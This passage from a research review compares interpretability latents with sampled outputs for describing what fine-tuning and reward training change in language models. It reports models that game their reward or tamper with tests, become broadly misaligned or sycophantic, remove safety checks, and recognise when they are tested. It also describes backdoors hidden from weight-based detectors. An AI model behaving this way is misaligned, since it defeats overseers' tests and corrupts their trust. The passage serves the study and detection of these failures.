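| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base model, steered with $\alpha = 10$ | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Base model, steered with $\alpha = 20$ | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering at the best strength matched the trained model on all three measures, and random directions did not have the same effect. Steering too strongly made the model useless. In one example, the base model correctly got 7 but left out the wrapper, so it failed the strict test. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

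Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate, which gives an estimate of how much of the gain comes from formatting. The product is $0.275 \times 0.092 = 0.025$ for the base model and $0.308 \times 0.533 = 0.164$ after training. If only the tag rate had changed, the product would have been $0.275 \times 0.533 = 0.147$, so formatting accounts for nearly 90% of the rise.

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain, but none of the published figures gives 80%. Steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and training raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered slightly more than the whole gain. The published confidence intervals imply about 120 problems per condition, which would mean the base model solved 6 problems by the strict test, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. With so few problems, steering's true effect could be anywhere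 from about half the gain from training to about double it. The comparison also uses the best of the four steering doses tested, 10, which favours steering.

The sample is too small to show that either steering or training improved mathematical ability. On lenient accuracy, the trained model solved about 4 more problems than the base model and the steered one about 7 more, and chance could easily explain both differences. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a few directions are enough to make this model put its answers in the rewarded format. An earlier analysis by the same researchers used only lenient accuracy and much larger doses, and wrongly concluded that steering was useless or harmful.

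The causal evidence also comes from one small model. In versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the most amplified latents again fired on formatting, but the researchers call their causal tests on those models inconclusive.

### Changes that formatting does not explain

When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the tag rate reached 0.983 and lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Lenient accuracy doesn't depend on the wrapper, so the wrapper cannot explain its increase. If this test also had 120 problems, as the fractions suggest, the model went from 36 correct answers to 49. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 13, so the evidence for better reasoning is moderate.

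They also checked whether the base model could already solve the problems that training had apparently taught it to solve. Using a related maths model, they found 29 word problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the version from before training, and it solved every problem at least once. On average, 23.5% of the sampled answers were right. The original test had counted these problems as failures because it used only one answer per problem, built from the most probable token at each step.

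Showing the base model a few worked examples in its prompt raised its accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 0.396 to 0.748, almost the trained model's 0.760. On a harder set, examples raised it from 0.360 to 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614. Training therefore added little beyond what a better prompt could achieve on the easier problems, but examples recovered only about a third of the gain on the harder ones.

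The trained model keeps a group of latents associated with arithmetic active while it writes a solution, whereas in the base model they fade. The prompt-end measurement is not designed to detect this change. Removing these latents from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on the school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a group of formatting latents changed it by less than 0.01. Forcing the arithmetic latents on in the base model recovered only 0.06 of a gain of about 0.34, so this part of the change is not a fixed direction that can simply be added.

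In one run, the model learned to exploit its reward by outputting a bare answer in tags. Its answers to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. On problems outside the training set, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic latents stayed active. A researcher who examined the model only on new problems would have missed the exploit in both the text and these latents.

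Whether a reward can create a concept the base model lacks remains open. The paper announces a benchmark with artificially constructed concepts to test this, but reports no outcome for it in its results or appendices.

### Crosscoders after preference training

Crosscoders should be better suited to finding new concepts, since they are used to look for latents with a direction in only one of the two models. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used them to study a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model trained further with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). SimPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning, so the study tests training on preferences rather than directly on a reward model's score.

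The researchers wanted to know why people preferred the SimPO model to the original chat model. Its rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was 20 points higher. Correcting for style reduced the overall gain to 15 points and turned a 10-point gain on maths into a 12-point loss.

They first compared the two chat models directly, using a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20. They found no latent specific to either model, and most latents had a relative norm difference between 0.3 and 0.6. This is consistent with training that changed how often the model uses concepts it already had, so it does not show that nothing changed.

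They then took an indirect approach, comparing each chat model with the base model both derive from. After the researchers filtered the latents with Latent Scaling, 113 remained specific to the ordinary chat model and 92 to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus sorted these latents into 30 categories in 7 classes, using the documents that activated each one most strongly, and the researchers compared the share of latents in each class. The last column of the table is reconstructed because the published percentages fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, rather than 113 and 92.

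| Class of latent | Ordinary chat model | SimPO model | Reported change | Implied number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Information processing | 16.96% | 17.98% | +6.0% | 19 → 16 |
| Format and structure | 10.71% | 11.24% | +4.9% | 12 → 10 |
| Managing user interaction | 14.29% | 12.36% | −13.5% | 16 → 11 |
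| Specialized capabilities, such as code and maths | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 → 21 |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 → 4 |

The headline result, a 32.8% rise in the share of safety-related latents, thus comes from one additional latent and a smaller total. A gap that large between two such samples would arise by chance about one time in three. Two classes lost latents but still grew in share. The larger changes in the abstract involve even fewer latents. The 151.7% rise in instruction-following is consistent with a doubling, possibly from one latent to two, and the 68.5% fall in hallucination management is consistent with a drop from four latents to one.

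The counts also come from two separately trained crosscoders, and the number of latents for a behaviour does not measure how strongly a model shows it. Boughorbel and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish that the latent differences cause the performance differences. The latent counts only partly match the LMArena results. The smaller share of technical latents fits the SimPO model's lower maths score after the style correction, but the model still gained 6 points on coding. Instruction-following had the largest reported rise in latents, yet the model's 8-point gain in that category was smaller than its overall gain.

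### A reasoning model with no new latents

Minder and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly by comparing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a version that Nvidia had trained further through a long period of reinforcement learning. They trained their crosscoders on 50 million tokens each of chat and mathematical reasoning.

Nearly all of the L1 crosscoder's apparent latents were false, and the BatchTopK crosscoder flagged none. Latent Scaling, which is more sensitive, found no latents with a ratio below 0.2 and only two below 0.4. The medical model, which was trained on a narrow subject, had 13 below 0.2 and 55 below 0.4. By this measure, the reinforcement learning changed the model's activations less than the medical training did.

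This is evidence against large new concepts at the layer studied, but it is limited because the reasoning text came from a public dataset. A habit that the reward had strengthened would be most visible in the trained model's own answers.

Earlier work had suggested that training leaves old concepts in place. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a model still had internal directions associated with toxicity after preference training made it write less toxic text. If that account is right, the model learned to avoid using those directions, and comparing when concepts are active before and after training would be more likely to reveal the change than searching for concepts that had disappeared.

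Minder and colleagues cite this work among several studies that describe fine-tuning as mainly shifting capabilities the model already had. They argue that conclusive evidence for this is still missing, and their crosscoder cannot provide it.

### Persona latents

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. They looked for concepts the model already had that became more active after training. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

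"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" uses an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o over some of the model's original training text. The researchers applied the same SAE to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on about 6,000 examples of bad advice or insecure code. They computed each latent's average activation in both models over 44 prompts that might draw out misbehaviour, then ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 to see which ones changed its behaviour, and narrowed the set to ten.

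A dictionary trained only on the original text can describe a new behaviour only with concepts from that text. Fixed-SAE Track includes the later checkpoints in its training data, so it could in principle learn a latent for a concept that appears during reinforcement learning.

The strongest of the ten latents, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The rise in this latent alone distinguished every misaligned model in their set from every aligned one. Several of the other latents concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned morally questionable characters from its original training text, and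 that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens these characters because they make such answers more likely.

Their evidence on latents comes from models trained to imitate examples, not from models trained on a reward. In separate experiments, they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. These models also became broadly misaligned, and more so when the starting model had no safety training. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suspect that the reward strengthened something already present in the model.

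The reasoning of o3-mini, which could be read directly, gave similar evidence. Before the training, it often stated that the model was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, the reasoning of models rewarded for bad advice sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". A grading model found such references on many more prompts for these models than for models rewarded for accurate advice. The match with the latents is suggestive, but the latents came from GPT-4o and the reasoning from o3-mini.

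### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also studied two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. One, from the o3-mini family, learned during reinforcement learning to tamper with the tests that checked its code. By the end of training, it did so about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader hardly ever did. The other, GPT-4o, learned to cheat by imitation rather than by pursuing a reward, from 6,000 example answers that modified, skipped or hardcoded tests.

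Neither model gave a misaligned answer on the main test of 44 prompts. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent was still more active than in a control model trained on honest code, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice. The researchers call this suggestive evidence of an early warning.

The warning is early only relative to that one test, because sampled text did reveal the problem when the researchers tested other behavior. On questions that needed a tool the model did not have, both cheating models more often gave a confident answer. Both were also more likely to remove safety checks when doing so helped them complete a task.

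They repeated the ranking on the cheating GPT-4o with prompts from the deception, sabotage and hallucination tests, and kept the 100 latents that stood out most. When they steered with these latents, one for deceiving people raised the deception score second most, and one for descriptions of crimes raised the sabotage score most. The study is preliminary, but they found latents that seem more closely related to the cheating than the persona latent is.

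The researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. To see what would happen without such prompts, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100 of the 2.1 million. An auditor reading those 100 would probably have noticed these four, but would have had no test to determine which of the 100 mattered.

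The latent's activity also rose substantially when 5% of the training examples were insecure code or harmful health advice, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score became positive when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. These models were again trained on examples, so the result does not show that the latent's activity would also rise before the score during training on a reward.

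Neither the written-reasoning count nor the latent comparison included the o3-mini model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The count covered the models rewarded for bad advice, and the comparison covered GPT-4o. The evidence about the o3-mini model comes from its behaviour, including the deception and sabotage tests.

### Latents in developers' system cards

Developers have begun to compare latents across the training of commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. It uses both activations and the amplified next-token probabilities that had made the model say more often that a scenario was a test.

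*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of online posts, reports that Anthropic's researchers found that SAE latents related to evaluations fired more often over the course of post-training, which is all the training after a model first learns to predict text. One of these latents concerned AI safety.

The latents affected behaviour as well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that they activated on invented emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concludes that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influences its behaviour even when it does not mention being tested.

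People who only read the answers would partly miss this change. Sonnet 4.5's post-training included several kinds of training, so comparing the model at the start and end of post-training cannot show that a reward caused the latents to fire more often.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, though Anthropic considers the trend worth watching. These findings are about the finished model, so they do not show when in training the ability developed.

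Anthropic has also used latents to search text from reinforcement learning. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that samples transcripts at intervals during post-training and uses SAE latents for reward hacking, deception, awareness of tests and distress. Such monitoring can show that a known concept is active during training, before there is a finished model to compare with the base. It could miss a habit that none of the latents chosen beforehand represents.

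## Do the two kinds of description agree?

A latent and a sentence about behaviour can't match directly, because a latent is a direction in a model's activations and the sentence is a claim about text, such as "the fine-tuned model uses more tables". To compare them, a researcher has to use one to make a prediction about the other. If a latent fires only in the fine-tuned model, at the end of questions about prices, the researcher can predict more tables in that model's answers to those questions. From the sentence about tables, the researcher can predict that some concept related to tables is active more often or more strongly inside the fine-tuned model.

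Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid this step by converting every method's result into ranked lists of tokens. They planted five backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, in copies of the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a method scores well when it ranks "whale" near the top. On the unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining, which uses only next-token probabilities, did as well as any method that reads activations or weights. This scoring requires a telltale word that the researcher chooses in advance, so it can't assess a finding such as "gives shorter answers". Researchers can check broader findings by testing a latent on new text, steering with it, or measuring how much of the output difference the latents account for.

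### Checking a latent on new text

A researcher can rewrite a latent as a hypothesis about outputs and test it on new prompts, as Kempf and colleagues do with a describer's hypotheses. This requires a guess, because a latent's label usually describes the text on which it fires, not what the model does next. For example, Minder and colleagues showed that one chat-specific latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on questions that need information the model lacks, such as the current gold price. A researcher might guess that the chat model then admits it doesn't know the price, and does so more often than the base model, but testing this requires answers from both models.

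A researcher can also use a latent to choose prompts. The describer's hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 ordinary prompts. If a latent fires on prompts of that kind, the researcher can collect 500 of them and get many more answers that are relevant to the hypothesis. Both models must answer the same selected prompts, or the test becomes circular, as it partly did in the Diplomacy study.

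### Steering in both directions

In the clearest steering result after reward training, Du and colleagues added formatting latents to a small chat model, which then used the required answer wrapper about as often as the trained model. But adding a direction is weak evidence on its own, because adding it strongly enough can produce behaviour the fine-tuned model never shows.

A better experiment also removes the change from a model that has it and tries a scrambled version as a control. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes solutions and learns from the next-token probabilities that a stronger teacher gives at each step. A student that first trained on the teacher's solutions averaged 22.0% on three sets of competition maths problems, compared with 17.6% for a student without this warm-up.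 Adding the warm-up's changes in latent strengths to the second student, without altering its weights, brought its accuracy close to the first student's. Taking the same changes away from the first student removed most of its advantage. Applying the changes to shuffled latents had neither effect. The outcome was a test score, so the experiment links the latents to accuracy but doesn't show whether a describer would have noticed any difference in the text.

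*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) does preference training by teaching an adapter to steer an SAE's latents. It reports that in the larger of its two models, with 9 billion parameters, style latents had nearly six times as much effect on the training objective as alignment latents. This fits the output-level evidence that reward models overvalue bold type, lists and length. An automated classifier assigned the style and alignment categories, however, and its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

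### How much of the output gap the latents explain

Steering usually examines a few latents at a time. Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version the whole dictionary captures. They ran both models on 512 chat requests and the chat model's answers to them. At layer 13, they replaced the chat model's activation with a mixture built from both models, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on it. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. A divergence of zero would mean that the mixture contained everything the later layers needed to reproduce the chat model's predictions.

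A crosscoder divides each model's activation into the part that its latents rebuild and the error that they leave over:

$$\mathbf{h}^{m}(x) = \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{m}(x)$$

The researchers could therefore take either part from either model. In the table, "gap closed" is the reduction in divergence compared with using the base activation unchanged. The researchers skipped the first token of each answer and reported the next nine separately.

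| Part rebuilt by latents | Error | Gap closed, whole answer | Gap closed, first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 0% | 0% |
| Chat model | Base model | 59% | 78% |
| Base model | Chat model | Slightly more than 59% | Much less than 78% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 100% | 100% |

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results here, so the L1 crosscoder captures about as much of the difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, although it wrongly assigns many shared concepts to the chat model.

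Over whole answers, the chat model's error term closes at least as much of the gap as all the latents together. The error has no latents and therefore no labels, so reading the dictionary doesn't show what the error contains. Its 59% and the latents' 59% add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive and, for small changes, grows roughly with the square of the change. If the two parts were equally large and had unrelated effects, supplying either one would close half the gap. If they had identical effects, either one would close three quarters. Values near 59% suggest that their effects overlap a little, so the latents' 59% doesn't mean that they miss the other 41%.

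The latents describe the difference between the two models best at the start of an answer, where that difference is also largest. The divergence on the first nine tokens is more than three times the average over the whole answer. These tokens often determine whether the model refuses and how it opens. What the latents miss matters more later in the answer, when the model is working through the content. A describer that reads whole answers can report that one model stops sooner or makes more false claims. Those differences depend largely on later tokens, so the crosscoder may have no latent for them.

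Even the 78% overstates what a researcher could learn from a list of new concepts, because it uses all 73,728 latents, including the many that both models share. To find out which latents matter, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and added each half separately to the base activation. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. This is good evidence that relative norm difference ranks BatchTopK latents correctly. The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, but a ranking by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

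The better half still contains 1,588 latents, about 12 times the 134 classed as chat-specific under the usual cut-off. Copying the chat model's entire activation on only the template tokens, without a dictionary, worked as well as or slightly better than using those 1,588 latents.

The gap also excludes whatever chat training changed above layer 13, because every condition uses the chat model's layers there. Those changes could be large, since Du and colleagues found that reward training changed their model most near its output.

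### Where the two comparisons differ

The table gives one example of each combination of results. "Seen" means that the comparison the researchers ran detected the change.

| | Seen in activations | Not seen in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in outputs | After reward training on maths, the model used the required answer wrapper more often, and formatting latents became more active. | Voters preferred the SimPO version of Gemma 2 9B, but a direct crosscoder comparison found no latent specific to either model. |
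| Not seen in outputs | With 5% bad training examples, GPT-4o's misalignment score was still zero, but its toxic persona latent was already more active. | A model that had learned to give bare answers to its training problems still solved new ones at normal length, with its arithmetic latents active. |

The bare-answer exploit does not appear on new problems in either comparison because only the training problems bring it out. Petrowitsch and colleagues deliberately created the same situation by training versions of their backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The target word then ranked much lower in the lists from both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods run the models on ordinary text, where the penalty had removed most of the difference from the base model.

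Comparing the models' weights worked better against this defence. The best weight-based method put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including the penalized versions. But the researchers could hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by reordering a model's hidden units or by training only the layers that read from the residual stream. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining still found those backdoors. So if two methods read the same text and neither finds a difference, that is weak evidence that the models are the same.

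A change can also remain unexpressed. One model's assumption that its user was female hardly ever showed in ordinary chat, although researchers could read it from the model's activations. In other cases, the outputs change while the concepts inside the model stay the same. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares the directions of three concepts in a base model and in a model that learned to exploit its reward on coding problems, and finds a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for all three. The study of toxicity after preference training likewise found the old directions still in place in a model that had become less toxic. Relative norm difference will usually miss such changes in how often or when a model uses a concept. Kassem and colleagues add that ordinary crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough to find subtle changes from fine-tuning, so the SimPO result may partly reflect the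 limits of the crosscoder.

Yu and colleagues developed a "swap readout" to measure how a model's use of its concepts changes. They trained a crosscoder on three models: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. To study one version of the student, they put its activation in both student positions and kept the teacher's activation fixed. Swapping one student version for another changes the input to latent $j$ by $\mathbf{s}_j \cdot \Delta\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{s}_j$ is the sum of the latent's two encoder directions for the student and $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is the difference between the two versions' activations on the same token, after rescaling both to a common size. The teacher's contribution cancels out, so a latent starts or stops firing only because the student's activation has changed.

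The teacher JustRL was the student's starting model after reinforcement learning. It had no latent of its own by the usual measure of direction lengths. The swap readout showed that a latent for the word "Wait" fired 34% less often in JustRL than in the starting model, and 35% less often in the student that learned from JustRL. Similarly, the steps that produce words such as "Wait", "maybe" and "So" were four to seven times over-represented among the 5% of steps where distillation changed next-token probabilities most.

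This is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of comparison can agree on where a change happens, but it depends on few latents. Such words account for six of the 50 latents that changed most with the JustRL teacher, and none with another teacher, which barely changed the student. This evidence also doesn't show whether people or a describer would notice the change in sampled text.

Other disagreements come from errors in reading the latents. The L1 penalty can make a shared latent look chat-specific, leading a reader to expect a new behaviour that may not exist and that sampled outputs would then correctly not show. A latent can also have an accurate label and still match no real difference in behaviour, as Jiralerspong and Bricken often found in the exclusive sections of their dictionary.

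Two correct descriptions can also look different because one is more abstract. For example, one of Kempf and colleagues' two accounts of Gemini's tables is about organizing information, and the other is about vertical bars and hyphens. A grader who compared only the sentences might record a disagreement, while a count of tables in new answers would support both. Labels for crosscoder latents often have the same problem.

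### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have compared a model overoptimized against a frozen reward model with its starting model using both sampled outputs and internal activations. The closest is *IR³*, in which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning on a known reward model. They trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four answers from the starting model. In theory, the network's score is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed an answer's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. In tests with five known reward models, the network ranked answers much as the real reward model did, with an average rank correlation of 0.865.

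They then trained an SAE on this network and looked for latents that raised the score of answers known to exploit the reward. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such latents, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. A score based on latents of this kind ranked a random exploiting answer above a random ordinary one 86–91% of the time, depending on the type of exploit.

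The SAE reads activations from the separate network, which was trained only on text from the two models, so *IR³* is an output-level method, like the reader SAE. The researchers also needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of each exploit to choose the latents, so they acknowledge that their method can't find an exploit that nobody suspects.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), the same team, Beigi, Jin and colleagues, measured how Llama 3.1 8B changed when trained against a frozen reward model in three separate settings. In one, the rate of sycophancy, meaning giving way when a user disagrees with a correct answer, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. In another, average answer length rose from 142 to 341 tokens, and in the third, the share of coding answers that gamed the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. These models would suit a comparison of the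 two kinds of description, but the researchers trained their detector on the reward model's activations and did not compare the trained model's activations with those of its starting model.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that answers with similar activations in the trained model's deep layers tend to receive similar reward scores. They feed those activations to the reward model so that it can adapt during training. Their aim is to correct the reward, so they don't describe what the model has learned. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses SAEs to compare a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking with a control, on identical prompts. However, the fine-tuned model learned from written examples, without a reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes,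 as future work, monitoring SAE latents while a model trains against a reward.

### An experiment with a planted flaw

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers need to know what training changed. They could take a frozen reward model and add a small bonus to its score for a chosen trait, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did in rubric-based training. They would then train copies of the same chat model against this reward with different values of $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, since a smaller penalty lets the model exploit the bonus more. Suppose that the trait is using a table, the bonus is 0.2 and the base model uses tables in 1% of its answers. If the reward otherwise scores answers with and without tables alike, the formula for the optimum gives these rates:

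| KL penalty $\beta$ | Share of answers with tables | Tables expected in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 355 |
| 0.025 | 97% | 968 |

Anyone would notice the flaw in the last row, but a difference of 27 tables to 10 would give a describer little to group. The useful result is the weakest training at which each method identifies the flaw. Real training would produce lower rates than these, so the researchers would have to measure the rate in each model.

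Testing only a bonus for tables would favour methods that work well on surface traits. Other flaws should include a bonus for agreeing with the user, which changes answers by degree, and a bonus that applies only to one subject, which most prompts would not reveal. Four flaws, four training strengths and three random seeds would give 48 models. Training on the same reward without a bonus, at each strength and seed, would add 12 controls. At ten hours each, the time Minder and colleagues needed for Gemma 2 2B, 60 crosscoders would take 25 days on a single graphics processor, so the computing time isn't prohibitive.

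The controls are essential. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when they compared a backdoored model only with its base, but the controls showed that fine-tuning on those prompts was enough to produce both. In reward training, a control would show which changes come from the original reward model and which from the planted bonus.

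One team would plant the flaws, and two others, who knew neither the flaws nor which models were controls, would look for them. One would receive only sampled answers and the other activations. Both would use the same prompts, drawn partly from training and partly from ordinary chat, and submit the same number of findings, each written as a sentence about behaviour. A grader would check whether any sentence described the planted flaw specifically enough to distinguish it from a list of decoys.

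Findings about anything other than the rewarded behavior would need their own check, because reward training can have real side effects. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, a model rewarded only for gaming code also became 22.5% more sycophantic, so a team that reported the sycophancy would be right. A finding should count as false only if new answers fail to confirm it, and researchers should separately count findings that also hold for the control. Some activation findings may have no visible effect on text, so researchers would have to test them by removing the latent from the trained model and seeing whether anything changes.

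Researchers could use the same models to run a version of the KL-gap test on both kinds of description. They would test the latents by repeating Minder and colleagues' replacement of activations. They could test the describer by putting its sentences into the base model's instructions and measuring how much closer this brings the base model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's. The two percentages would be only roughly comparable, because a model told to use more tables may use far more of them than the trained model does.
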